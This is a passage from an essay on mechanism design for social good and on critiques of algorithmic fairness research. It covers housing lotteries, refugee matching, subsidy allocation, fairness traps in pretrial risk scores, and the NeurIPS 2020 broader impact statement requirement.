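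None of this shows how far the rest of mechanism design changed, but the economist Piotr Dworczak gave one insider's view in *Inequality and Market Design*, published in *SIGecom Exchanges*, a newsletter that many of these researchers read. He wrote that policymakers often worry about inequality in the markets they control, but that mechanism designers had not done enough to develop a general theory of how to take it into account. He had been working on such a theory, partly with Scott Duke Kominers, a keynote speaker at the 2017 workshop, and hoped that computer scientists would help.

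### Housing lotteries and refugee families

New York City allocates affordable housing through repeated lotteries, and families can enter as many as they like. At the 2017 workshop, Peng Shi presented a study with Nick Arnosti of whether this is a good method. They showed that a city's goal of housing the most disadvantaged families conflicts with its goal of giving each family a flat that suits it.

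A city might hold ten housing lotteries, each in a different district, in which every entry has a 1 per cent chance of winning. A family in a homeless shelter will accept any flat, so it enters all ten and has almost a 10 per cent chance of getting one. A family with a tolerable home would move only to be near a parent's job, so it enters one lottery and has a 1 per cent chance. The needier family is more likely to win, although the city has not measured need. But the flat it wins may be at the other end of the city from its school, work and relatives.

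The city could instead hold a single draw to set everyone's place in line, and let families near the front turn down offers until the right flat comes up. Both families would then get flats that suit them. But the family with the tolerable home can also wait, so it would have the same chance of a flat as the family from the shelter. The city would match families to flats better but be less able to reach the neediest.

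Several policies that look different have nearly the same effect in Arnosti and Shi's model. Letting families enter only one lottery, for example, has the same effect as the single draw, because each family saves its entry for a flat it really wants. The published version, *Design of Lotteries and Wait-Lists for Affordable Housing Allocation* (2020), also examined which goal a city should put first to maximize total benefit. The city does more good by reaching the neediest families if a few are far worse off than everyone else, and by matching people well if needs are more alike. A city that cares more about the worst-off than about total benefit could reasonably choose differently.

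In his keynote, Kominers discussed refugee resettlement. Where refugees first settle affects their chances of finding work and schooling for years, but officials were assigning families largely ad hoc. A refugee family needs several things at once and in different amounts, whereas a child takes up one school place. This makes it difficult to adapt Boston's school assignment method, which seems a natural choice, by having refugees rank towns and towns set priorities.

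Suppose a town has housing for five people and two free school places. It could accept either a family of four with two school-age children, or both a mother with one child and a couple without children, who together need four beds and one school place. If the town provisionally keeps the larger family, it has to turn both smaller households away. If the larger family later gets a place somewhere it prefers, the town will have room for the smaller households, but they may have gone elsewhere by then. In school choice, one departing child leaves room for exactly one other, which is partly why deferred acceptance works so well there.

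David Delacrétaz, Kominers and Alexander Teytelboym built a model that handles several kinds of limits at once, and proposed different mechanisms for countries with different institutions. Teytelboym and Will Jones founded an organisation, Refugees' Say, to put some of these ideas into practice.

The model takes account of the towns' preferences as well as the refugees'. According to Abebe and Goldner, better matches might persuade more places to take people in. That is a practical reason to consider the towns' preferences, but somebody still has to decide which ones count. A preference for families whose children fit the available school places is easier to defend than a preference for families of one religion, though the model could represent both in the same way.

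### One subsidy and two households

*Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks* (2020), by the computer scientists Abebe, Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg, centres on this kind of choice. Assistance programmes often judge need by income or wealth. The paper also considers how exposed a household is to sudden losses, such as a medical bill or a broken-down car.

In their model, a household has some savings and a steady income, and shocks of varying size arrive at random. If the shocks ever use up the savings, the household is ruined. Actuaries use similar mathematics to work out how likely an insurance company is to run out of money.

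The importance of shocks is easy to see from a standard formula in that field. Let *u* be a household's savings, *c* its monthly income after ordinary spending, *λ* the average number of shocks a month and *m* their average size. If the sizes follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and income exceeds the average loss, the chance of eventual ruin is

(*λm*/*c*) × e^(−(1 − *λm*/*c*) × *u*/*m*).

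Two hypothetical households each have $2,000 in savings, $500 a month to spare and average losses of $400 a month. The first loses about $200 at a time, twice a month, and has an 11 per cent chance of ruin. The second loses about $4,000 at a time, once every ten months, and has a 72 per cent chance of ruin because a typical shock is twice its savings. An official who looked only at income and savings would treat the two households the same.

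The next question is whom to help. Suppose an agency can give a subsidy to only one of two households. Household A will be ruined with probability 0.90 without the subsidy and 0.85 with it. For Household B, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10.

| | A's risk | B's risk | Expected number of ruins | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Subsidy to A | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
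| Subsidy to B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The expected number of ruined households is the sum of the two risks. An agency that wants to minimize this number should help B. Over a hundred such pairs, it could expect about 100 ruined households instead of 125. An agency that wants to protect the most vulnerable household should help A, since that is the only way to lower the highest risk.

Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg studied both objectives and gave optimal or nearly optimal algorithms for a range of cases. An algorithm can find the best way to spend the money, even with thousands of households, but the agency must first choose the objective. In this example, that choice determines which household gets the subsidy.

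Each objective can lead to results that many people would reject. If the subsidy reduced A's risk only from 0.90 to 0.899, the second agency would still give it to A, despite the much larger improvement it could make for B. The first agency would never help A as long as the subsidy would reduce someone else's risk more. A compromise is to count A's ruin as worse than B's, perhaps because A has had a harder life. The subsidy prevents 0.05 expected ruins if it goes to A and 0.30 if it goes to B, so A should get it only if A's ruin counts more than six times as much. This threshold gives people something definite to debate, but they can't derive the right weight from the mathematics.

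### Hitzig's "normative gap"

In 2019 the workshop awarded its best-paper prize to Zoë Hitzig, a Harvard economist, for a paper on mechanism design and social justice (MD4SG, *3rd Workshop on Mechanism Design for Social Good*, 2019). The paper criticized mechanism design, and that year's panel discussed how theoretical models fall short when people try to put solutions into practice. The community was evidently willing to hear criticism, and Hitzig later helped to run its working group on inequality.

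The journal version, *The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019), examined how economists redesigned school assignment in Boston. It relied on a distinction in political philosophy between ideal theory, which describes what a just society would be like, usually assuming that people generally follow its rules, and non-ideal theory, which addresses what to do in an unjust society. Hitzig argued that mechanism designers can build an elaborate ideal theory of justice into a public policy, creating a "normative gap" between what policymakers wanted and what the design achieves.

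In 1974 a federal judge found that Boston had deliberately segregated its schools, and the struggle over busing children between neighbourhoods lasted for years. The economists' main requirements for the new procedure were that families should have nothing to gain by misstating their preferences and that no child should lose a place to somebody with lower priority. A procedure can fully meet both requirements while black and white children still go to different schools and the schools in poor districts remain bad.

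Hitzig also thought that mechanism design could make public policies harder to criticise, and called it a potential "technology of depoliticization". Parents can tell a school committee that it has neglected their district. If the committee replies that a proven algorithm made the assignments, the parents may find it harder to know what to object to.

Four of the economists who worked on Boston's new procedure, including Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, had already defended it in a 2006 paper subtitled *Strategy-Proofness as Equal Access*. They argued that the old system rewarded parents with the time and contacts to work out how to game it, so letting parents rank schools honestly was itself a matter of justice. The old rules also contained moral choices, which were harder to see because nobody had written them down as requirements. This seems a good defence of the change, but it doesn't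 close the gap Hitzig described. A procedure can remove one unfairness and leave a much larger one untouched, and people may then think the matter is settled.

Two later papers that cite Hitzig suggest ways to narrow the gap. In a 2024 paper, Kyle Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez describe how the US Army changed the way it assigns new officers to its branches, as an example of what they call minimalist market design. The designer finds out what an institution is trying to achieve, identifies where its current rules fail, and changes only those parts. The aims then come from the institution instead of the economist, which helps most when those aims are good. Ali Shirali, Jessie Finocchiaro and Abebe looked for ways to let the people affected help choose the objective as well as say which items they want.

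### Who decides what is good

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, made the broader objection in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019) that many computer scientists wanted to work for "social good" but few had explained what they meant by it. They tended to rely on a vague sense that some things, such as crime and poverty, are bad and that any project aimed at them must be good. But people disagree for political reasons about which projects are good. A researcher may see a tool that helps the police as a contribution to public safety, while residents who already have too many encounters with the police may see it as a threat.

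Green also compared the field's approach to a greedy algorithm, which takes whatever step looks best at the moment. Suppose a cashier has coins worth 4, 3 and 1 and must make 6 with as few coins as possible. The greedy method takes the 4 first and then needs two 1s, although two 3s would have been enough. In Green's view, researchers who look for the next technical improvement can likewise end up with a worse result than if they had first thought about the larger change they wanted. Green argued that the common reply, that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good, assumes the small improvement is good, when it may lead away from a better solution.

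The objection fits the early language of MD4SG fairly well. In 2017 the organisers wrote that progress on housing or health care could improve "societal welfare", without defining the term. But some participants knew that it needed a definition. In a talk at the first workshop, Vincent Conitzer asked whose utility a measure of social welfare should count and how much weight each person should get. He and his colleagues treated the question as a voting problem. Each person says how bad one harm is compared with another, for instance how many bags of rubbish are as harmful as using a gallon of petrol, and a rule combines the answers into a single exchange rate.

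The paper on income shocks also avoids the worst of Green's criticism, since it states two objectives and shows that they can favour different people. But voting on an objective or writing it down does not make it right. A majority may care little about a small group's losses, and an agency may adopt the first objective only because its results look better in an annual report.

By 2019 the organisers were more specific about whom they hoped to help, and wrote of "historically underserved and marginalized communities". The later name replaced "social good" with "equity and access". EAAMO explained that the old name no longer described the range of its work, and its explanation did not mention Green. "Equity" and "access" also need defining. The organisation acknowledges that they can be hard to evaluate, and regards mathematics as a powerful way to define them precisely. Green would probably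 reply that people must settle much of the disagreement before anyone can write the definition.

### Fairness in the two fields

By 2021, researchers in machine learning and mechanism design had spent several years studying fairness, often without using each other's methods. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio et al., 2021) reviews the two literatures and sets out what each field could learn from the other. Its seven authors included Raghavan; Ana-Andreea Stoica, who had helped to organise MD4SG; and Faidra Monachou, who had co-chaired MD4SG's 2020 workshop.

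They found that machine learning usually treats fairness as a constraint, such as equal error rates, while mechanism design usually makes fairness or welfare part of the objective. A lender subject to a constraint has no reason to be fairer than it requires. In mechanism design, the designer gives each person's well-being a weight and looks for the rules that produce the largest weighted total. But welfare economists rarely explain how to choose the weights, as the household example also shows.

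Most fairness metrics in machine learning treat a positive decision as equally valuable to everybody, whereas mechanism designers assume that people want different things. Two of their main ideas are envy-freeness, which means that nobody would prefer somebody else's share, and equitability, which means that everybody values their own share equally.

Suppose Ann and Ben divide a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ann likes only the chocolate, while Ben likes both halves equally. If each gets half of each flavour, each has half of what they value, so the division is equitable and neither envies the other. If Ann gets all the chocolate and Ben all the vanilla, Ann has everything she values and Ben still has half. Neither envies the other, but the division is no longer equitable. Both divisions give each person the same amount of cake, so a rule based only on the amount of cake cannot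 distinguish them.

This concern with what people gain matters for machine learning because fairness constraints can do harm. Finocchiaro and colleagues cite work by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen showing that requiring equal treatment between groups can sometimes leave every group worse off. A constraint can also do harm over time. If a lender approves more applicants from a poor group to equalise approval rates, and many of them default, those who default will see their credit scores fall and find it harder to borrow later.

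Machine learning researchers had also tended to treat people as fixed data points, whereas mechanism designers expect people to react to the rules. If a university relies on a test, richer applicants can pay for coaching, and a score that once measured ability will partly measure money. If the university raises its pass mark to compensate, it makes admission harder for poorer applicants who had no coaching. But some reactions are welcome, such as when a student studies harder and learns more. Kleinberg and Raghavan had worked on rules that reward this kind of effort instead of tricks that only raise the score.

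Economists also had several explanations of why discrimination occurs, which suggest different remedies. An employer may dislike a group, in which case better information about applicants will not help. Better information would help if the employer has no prejudice but uses group membership as a clue to skills that are hard to observe. In a third explanation, members of a group expect employers to reject them and therefore don't pay for training, and their lack of training confirms the employers' low expectations. A program that learned from such an employer's records could predict quite accurately and help keep the situation going.

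Mechanism designers could also learn from machine learning researchers. They often assume that people can state their preferences, or that the designer knows how the available information relates to the truth. This is reasonable when a family ranks schools, but less so when a company guesses what millions of people want from their past clicks. The guesses will sometimes be wrong, and machine learning researchers had developed ways to check whether the errors fall mostly on one group. Envy-freeness, by contrast, usually compares individuals, so a division can satisfy a relaxed version of it and still leave one group worse off overall. Conitzer and others had begun to adapt the idea to groups.

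Finocchiaro and colleagues also recommended research on what ordinary people consider fair, which mechanism designers had mostly left out. Experts disagree about whom such studies should survey. Some want the views of the general public, while others prefer to ask specialists or the people affected, partly because members of the public may share the prejudices that the system is supposed to avoid.

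Online advertising shows why fairness researchers need both machine learning and mechanism design. A machine learning model predicts who will click on an advertisement, and an auction then decides who sees it. Suppose an employer bids ten cents to show a job advertisement to anybody, and a fashion company bids fifteen cents to reach women. The employer will win the auctions for men and lose those for women, so only men will see the job. Neither advertiser has discriminated against women in hiring, and the model may predict everybody's clicks equally well, so a researcher who checked only the model would miss the problem. The predictions may also come from past discrimination, which a researcher could miss by studying only the auction.

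Facebook removed some targeting options for housing, credit and job advertisements after a lawsuit, but later studies found the audiences could still be skewed even when the advertiser had not targeted anyone. An employer could correct this by running separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets, but the new rules forbid that because other advertisers had used the same options to exclude people. The platform could still change the auction rules, and several groups of researchers had proposed ways to do so. Finocchiaro and colleagues thought such problems would need both machine learning and mechanism design, as well as knowledge of law and society that neither field could supply.

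## The charge that fairness research takes an unjust world as given

A fairness metric compares how a program treats different groups at the moment of a decision. It leaves out how people came to face that decision and what happens to them afterwards. If a county jails people who cannot afford bail, a program that errs equally often for black and white defendants does not change that practice. Around 2018, researchers publishing in the new venues began to argue that this omission was a fault in the whole approach.

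Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) made an early version of this charge in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, a paper for the KDD conference. They asked whether it is fair to build a system at all, whether there is a fair way to build it, and whether its results are fair. Researchers had worked almost entirely on the last two questions. Scientists already accepted the use of social media posts to predict mental illness, for instance, but many users were angry when Facebook sorted teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless". Making the predictions equally accurate for every group would not have answered their complaint.

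### Fairness inside a model

Ben Green and Lily Hu, both then at Harvard, made the argument at an ICML workshop in Stockholm. *The Myth in the Methodology* (Green and Hu, 2018) criticised the two main ways of defining fairness. One is the rule of Dwork and colleagues that similar people should get similar treatment. People can agree with this rule and still disagree about who is similar. Two defendants may each have missed one court date, one because he left the state and the other because her bus didn't come. The rule doesn't settle the moral question of whether they count as similar.

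The other way is to compare statistics between groups, as both sides did in the COMPAS dispute. Green and Hu objected that people are also owed some things regardless of how others are treated. COMPAS was often wrong about defendants of both races, which is a reason for concern even if the error rates are equal. The comparison also does not show whether the score serves a just purpose.

Green and Hu also objected to the theorems of 2016 and 2017, which start from a difference in the recorded reoffending rates of black and white defendants. They traced that difference to segregation, police brutality and underfunded public services. In their view, even a perfectly calibrated score punishes black defendants for having lived in such conditions. They disliked the phrase "impossibility of fairness" too, because the proofs rule out only a combination of three statistics. They feared that people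 would conclude that every choice was equally good just because none was easy.

They go too far in claiming that if society found ways to reduce reoffending, the algorithm would not account for the change. A court can retrain a program on newer records, although it would have to wait for them and use outdated scores in the meantime.

### Five traps and one risk score

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, presented at the second FAT* in Atlanta in January 2019, was the fullest statement of the criticism. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) examined abstraction, the basic programming habit of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Fairness researchers had treated fairness as a property of the box. They argued that fairness belongs to a whole court or labour market, so calling a piece of software fair by itself is a category error.

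The critics were insiders. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had helped to organise FAT/ML, and the paper used their own method of repairing biased data as an example of the problem. The critics called most papers in the field excellent on their own terms and offered their criticism as "constructive reform". They described five traps and illustrated most of them with a pretrial risk score. A county might use such a score to predict which defendants will miss a court date, so that a judge can decide whether to release them, set bail or keep them in jail.

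Developers fall into the framing trap if they model only part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants in each racial group score low enough to be recommended for release. Judges overrule the recommendation and detain 5 of the 70 white defendants and 15 of the 70 black defendants. The court now releases 65 per cent of white defendants and 55 per cent of black defendants, although the two groups were recommended for release at the same rate. Selbst and colleagues wanted designers to model at least one social element, such as the judge's behaviour.

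People can fall into the portability trap when they move a tool from one setting to another. Programmers value reusable code, so the county might adapt software that an employer uses to screen job applicants. A manager may waste an hour on an interview if the employer's program wrongly passes an applicant, but a person whom the court's program wrongly flags may stay in jail. A definition of fairness that suits hiring may therefore be wrong for a court, and even two courts may need different definitions. The group cited the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

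Following this advice can put a researcher at a disadvantage. A model that includes the habits of the judges in one county may be fairer there, but it is harder to present as the kind of general method that machine learning conferences usually favor.

The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. Equal error rates do not give a defendant the chance to show that the clerk recorded a missed court date by mistake. The law works largely through procedures of this kind. Under American employment law, an employer whose test fails the 80 per cent rule may reply that the test is necessary for the job, and the worker may then point to an equally good test that discriminates less. Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and others had turned the 80 per cent rule into a formula, which leaves out these later steps. For the county, Selbst and colleagues suggested a model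 that people can interpret and a formal way for defence lawyers to challenge its results.

In the next trap, the ripple effect trap, designers forget that a new tool changes the place where people use it. Judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a company is intruding on their work. Defendants who learn that the questionnaire counts their friends' arrests may lie. If judges also see the score at sentencing, they may think more about preventing new crimes and less about rehabilitation, which has no score. After an election, officials may use the score to keep more people in jail, even though it was meant to reduce the jail population.

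Finally, people fall into the solutionism trap when they never consider doing without the technology. The county could release nearly everyone charged with a non-violent offence and would then need no score for them. The group advised researchers to go through the traps in reverse order, asking whether to build anything before choosing a fairness metric. But if the law requires a risk score, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, the group thought researchers should build it while watching for the other four traps.

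The framing trap has the best evidence, because researchers had observed judges ignoring scores or applying them inconsistently. For the other traps, the group relied more on the history of other technologies. They also asked designers to compare a proposed score with what judges already do. That comparison can favour the score, since a judge without one may be biased too. Fish and Stark found the traps useful but thought the paper gave designers too little detailed guidance on building a model. They proposed that designers check, among other things, whether a model is faithful to the value it is meant to represent and whether the people it affects can contest it.

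### The moral assumptions behind a proof

A. Feder Cooper of Cornell made a narrower criticism in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper, 2020), a NeurIPS workshop paper. Cooper observed that researchers carefully state the mathematical assumptions of a proof but often leave out the moral ones. A proof about fairness can then be valid and still recommend something unfair.

One of Cooper's two cases was a study by Srivastava and colleagues, who surveyed people to find out which fairness metric best matched their intuitions. They called their work descriptive, but they also recommended the metric that people preferred. Cooper pointed out that this recommendation assumes people are good judges of fairness and roughly agree about it. But Americans have argued for decades about affirmative action, which some see as a remedy for discrimination and others as discrimination itself.

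The other case was a proof by Dutta and colleagues about the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They attributed the trade-off to data that describe disadvantaged people less well. Exam results, for instance, may be a poorer guide to ability among students from worse schools. They proved that collecting more information about the disadvantaged group could make a classifier fairer without changing anything for the privileged group. Cooper replied that data collection is often a form of surveillance, that the American authorities have long watched minorities, and that the proposal would improve the fairness metric by watching them more while leaving privileged people alone.

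Cooper's objection depends on who collects the data and why. Some activists who oppose risk scores are trying to give courts a new kind of data, which shows the support a defendant has in the community. But Dutta and colleagues had not discussed the matter at all, which was Cooper's complaint. Cooper recommended that researchers state their moral assumptions and vary them, as they would a mathematical assumption, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

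### "A Mulching Proposal"

A satirical version of the criticism came from outside the new conferences. In *A Mulching Proposal*, written for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) pretended to help a company that turns old people into food. An algorithm searches social media for people with few friends, a second program picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The public dislikes the plan, so the company asks the researchers to make it fair, accountable and transparent.

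The engineers audit the program and find that it selects 44.6 per cent of white men who are not transgender, 11.2 per cent of black women who are not transgender, and between 0.7 and 3.4 per cent of people in the transgender and non-binary groups. After they add data on 3,000 more people, the program selects between 41 and 57 per cent of every group. The figure for white men has not changed, so the company has made the rates more equal by killing more people in the other groups.

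For accountability, the drone gives each victim ten seconds to appeal. Relatives then have thirty days to object, and if they succeed, they can buy a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of birthday cards the victim received. In the discussion, the researchers imagine a reader objecting that the problem is less how the sausage gets made than "that they're making people into sausage".

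Keyes and colleagues cited FAT/ML's principles for accountable algorithms among the standards they had in mind. Under the fairness principle, developers were to avoid unjust impacts "when comparing across different demographics". An auditor who compares the improved machine's victims by race and gender will find little difference between the groups, and the principle does not require the auditor to ask whether the company should kill anyone.

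### The argument step by step

These critics had different targets, but most of what they said fits into one argument:

1. A fairness metric compares how a program treats different groups. It takes for granted the purpose of the decision, the recorded outcomes and what happens to people afterwards.
2. Any of these may be unjust.
3. A program can therefore meet the metric and still serve an unjust practice.
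4. When a program meets the metric, people tend to regard the whole practice as fair, or they work on improving the program instead of changing the practice.
5. Research that stops at the metric therefore helps to keep unjust practices going.

The third step follows from the first two, and the mulching machine illustrates it. The conclusion also needs the fourth step, a claim about how people behave. The critics gave reasons to expect this behaviour but little direct evidence of it. Someone who accepts the first three steps can still think fairness research does more good than harm, if officials treat a metric as one check among several.

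### Four roles for computing

In January 2020, Abebe and colleagues replied to the critics in the paper that named the normative turn. They accepted that a technical fix can distract from a deeper problem. For example, a college that uses an algorithm to equalise offers between groups may feel less pressure to help improve high schools in poor neighbourhoods. They also recognised an old tension between people who want to improve institutions step by step and people who want to replace them. Computing had obvious uses for the first group. Abebe and colleagues asked whether it could also help the second, and suggested four roles it might play.

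The first is as a diagnostic, which measures a problem without claiming to solve it. "Gender Shades" is one of their examples. In another, Abebe and others used search data from across Africa to learn what people wanted to know about health. Where there were few authoritative websites on a question, search results could offer natural cures for HIV instead of sound medical advice. The danger is that a measurement becomes a target. American regulators meant the 80 per cent rule as a warning sign of possible discrimination, but some employers' software now enforces it strictly while neglecting other kinds of bias.

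Computing acts as a formalizer when it requires people to say exactly what they want. At a bail hearing, the legally relevant risk is that the defendant will flee or hurt somebody. Many scores instead predict whether the defendant will miss any appointment, which people often do because they have no transport or have confused the dates. Because a program needs an exact definition of the outcome it predicts, a defence lawyer can see the mismatch and object. The model in the paper on income shocks similarly requires agencies to choose between two meanings of helping the needy. But Abebe and colleagues conceded that designers tend to choose whatever is easy to measure, and that they often build models to assess individuals when the institution is at fault.

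Computing serves as rebuttal when experts show what it cannot do, as the impossibility theorems did for risk scores. When the American immigration authorities planned software to predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", a group of computing experts wrote that no method could do this reliably. The authorities later dropped the plan. The danger of such a rebuttal is that authorities may respond by improving the tool. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty noticed this in debates about surveillance cameras. Opponents kept saying that the cameras did not work, which implied that working cameras would be acceptable.

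The last role, synecdoche, is named after the rhetorical term for a part that stands for the whole, as when "hands" means workers. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes software that decides who gets welfare, housing or a visit from child-protection staff. Her real subject was poverty, but many people who would not read a book on poverty will read one about algorithms. They may come away thinking that the algorithm is the problem. When a Finnish company paid a prison for inmates to label data, much of the coverage appeared in the technology press, although prisons had exploited inmates' labour long before AI.

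### How much the reply answers

Abebe and colleagues accepted the first three steps of the critics' argument. They agreed that existing metrics inherit the limits of discrimination law, which looks at single decisions, and that the best alternative to a bad algorithm may be no algorithm. Their account of the 80 per cent rule also provides some of the better evidence for the fourth step. But they rejected the idea that computing research must therefore support the existing order. Their examples refute this, since a proof that a policy cannot work is technical research and can help people who want to abolish the policy.

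The reply only partly answers Green and Hu, who had complained that formulas hide moral judgements. A formula can also make such judgements explicit and open to debate, as it does at the bail hearing. But somebody has to look for them, and often nobody does. The papers Cooper examined later that year had appeared at leading conferences without anyone making their moral assumptions explicit.

The satire is harder to answer. The researchers who audited the mulching machine did diagnostic work, and did it well, but nothing in the description of that role covers when a researcher should refuse to help. Abebe and colleagues cited Nabil Hassein's case against improving face recognition and clearly took it seriously, but they left the decision to the individual researcher.

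The critics described what most fairness papers did, while the reply described what such papers could do. Both can be right if only a small share of fairness papers fit the four roles.

### Statistical and structural approaches since

Green (2021) returned to the problem in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, where he distinguished "formal" algorithmic fairness, which concerns a single decision, from "substantive" algorithmic fairness, which depends on whether an algorithm reduces injustice in practice. He recommended two kinds of reform, one to reduce the social differences between groups before anybody makes a decision, and another to reduce the harm to people the decision goes against.

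In the bail example, the county could pay for transport to court and offer people with high scores help instead of jailing them. The theorem about risk scores would still be true, but it would matter less, because paying for transport would bring the groups' base rates closer together and a wrong score would do less damage if it did not lead to jail. The proposal's weakness is that a computer scientist can do little of this alone.

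Officials sometimes combine the two approaches. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions a jurisdiction that adopted a risk score called the PSA together with commitments to abolish money bail and other structural reforms. A score can therefore accompany larger changes rather than replace them, although it is then hard to tell how much the score contributed. More than a hundred American civil rights organisations had by then opposed pretrial scores in their current form or raised serious concerns about them.

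By 2026 the structural criticism had reached the proceedings of ICML. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argued that researchers should measure the conditions people live in as well as their race or sex. They define a social determinant as a feature of a place or institution that social forces have shaped, such as school funding. A postcode is only a label for such conditions, which a government can change, for example by improving schools. Yet Adult, a standard dataset for testing fairness methods, has no addresses, and researchers often remove them from other data.

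Their figures show differences between rich and poor areas that a comparison by race and sex would miss. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one American health system, white women in poor areas had their first breast screening more than three years later on average than white women in rich areas, under the same guidelines. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues, 10,000 screenings in a poor area led to 1,367 early detections with the area's existing pattern of first screening ages and 1,461 with the rich area's pattern.

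They also proved a theorem about racial quotas at a selective college. Unless applicants from rich areas are far enough ahead academically, the quota sets a higher bar for majority applicants from poor areas than for minority applicants from rich ones. A larger quota makes this more likely, and so does narrowing the gap between areas. The model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation among applicants from the same area, so it leaves out discrimination within schools, which a quota might be meant to correct.

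One remedy Tang and colleagues propose is a new metric that compares outcomes between areas with different levels of deprivation. This would make structural injustice visible to engineers, but some of the original objections still apply, since a program could satisfy the metric and still serve a bad purpose. Green had explicitly declined to turn substantive equality into a formula. Tang and colleagues wanted to audit injustice so that governments could act on its causes, and a formula is easier to defend for that purpose than as a certificate of fairness.

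Others have looked for tests that consider the source of a difference. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) asks whether the evidence an algorithm uses would still hold in a world without structural injustice. It also points out that the same gap in performance should trouble us more in a society where the disadvantaged group suffers greater injustice, which equal error rates cannot capture. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) keeps the formal approach but allows the same classification to have different consequences for different groups. In a court, that might mean a milder response to a high score for one race than for another, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

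The word "structural" has acquired a second meaning. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis at Graz, uses it for any setting in which relationships between people or things affect the results, such as a social network or a ranking. Ferrara develops better statistical tests for small groups and methods for spreading visibility more evenly. Both are useful, but they address a different problem from the one the critics of 2018 raised.

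Some recent work comes closer to what Abebe and colleagues meant by rebuttal. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) asked whether an agency that looks for people in need should buy better predictions or check more people. In their model, the share of needy people the agency finds depends only on the share of the population it wants to reach, the share it can check, and the share of the variation in need that its predictions explain (*R*²).

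Suppose the agency wants to find the neediest 20 per cent of the population, can check 20 per cent and has predictions with an *R*² of 0.25. Their formula implies that it will find about 44 per cent of the neediest. Raising *R*² to 0.45, a large improvement, increases this to about 54 per cent. Checking 40 per cent of the population with the old predictions increases it to about 69 per cent. The agency should therefore hire more staff unless this costs more than about 2.4 times as much as the better predictions. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers supported the general result. The model assumes that checking somebody who doesn't need help does no harm, so the result does not carry over to scores used to decide whether to jail people.

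The critics' fourth step, about how people respond to a metric, has also become easier to study. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that predict which students will drop out, so that advisers can help them. Colleges usually buy these programs and can adjust the model's output but not the model itself. Six such adjustments, tested on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups.

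In the study, "fairness theatre" means that the numbers on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The study shows how real administrators could be misled, but not whether they would be, because it covered one college and simulated the restrictions in a company's contract. Two of the six adjustments used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged, and so helped groups that were already doing well.

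## The broader impact statement at NeurIPS 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, required authors to add a statement to each paper about its possible effects on society, good and bad. Researchers who submitted papers to FAccT or EAAMO had chosen to write about society, but the NeurIPS requirement also applied to people who proved theorems about optimisation and had never worked with data on defendants or borrowers.

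### The proposal to use peer review

The idea came from a blog post of March 2018, which Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later reissued as the paper *It's Time to Do Something*. They belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the ACM. They complained that computer scientists wrote only about the benefits of their inventions, as if doctors described a treatment and left out its side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Anyone proposing to automate a task would have to discuss the people who did it for a living, and anyone proposing a new blockchain would have to discuss its electricity use.

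As a first test of what was "reasonable", they suggested that authors discuss any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. The test is easy to apply, but it lets authors leave out harms that journalists haven't noticed, which a specialist may be the first to see.

Hecht and colleagues opposed rejecting conference papers for being likely to do more harm than good. They thought researchers who kept choosing harmful projects should instead struggle to get jobs or tenure, as plagiarists do. They were stricter about grants, since they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research likely to hurt them. They also invited readers to apply the proposal to the next paper they reviewed and to cite the post as their justification.

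### The rule and the ethics reviewers

NeurIPS announced its version of the broader impact statement in February 2020. The organisers wrote in their call for papers that authors were "required to include a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. If a paper was accepted, its authors also had to disclose their funding and competing interests.

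In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) recommended the proposal by Hecht and colleagues as background reading. People whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion did not apply, or use the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For everyone else, the organisers provided an outline with gaps to fill in. The organisers had therefore supplied the kind of boilerplate that Hecht and colleagues had worried authors would use.

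The organisers also promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. But in the call for papers they had reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, for instance if the data reinforced unfair bias or the main purpose was to injure people. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) thought the two positions conflicted. The positions can be reconciled, because a paper can have a poor statement and harmless research, or the reverse. Still, authors had a reason to be less frank, because describing a dangerous use of their work might have drawn a reviewer's attention to it.

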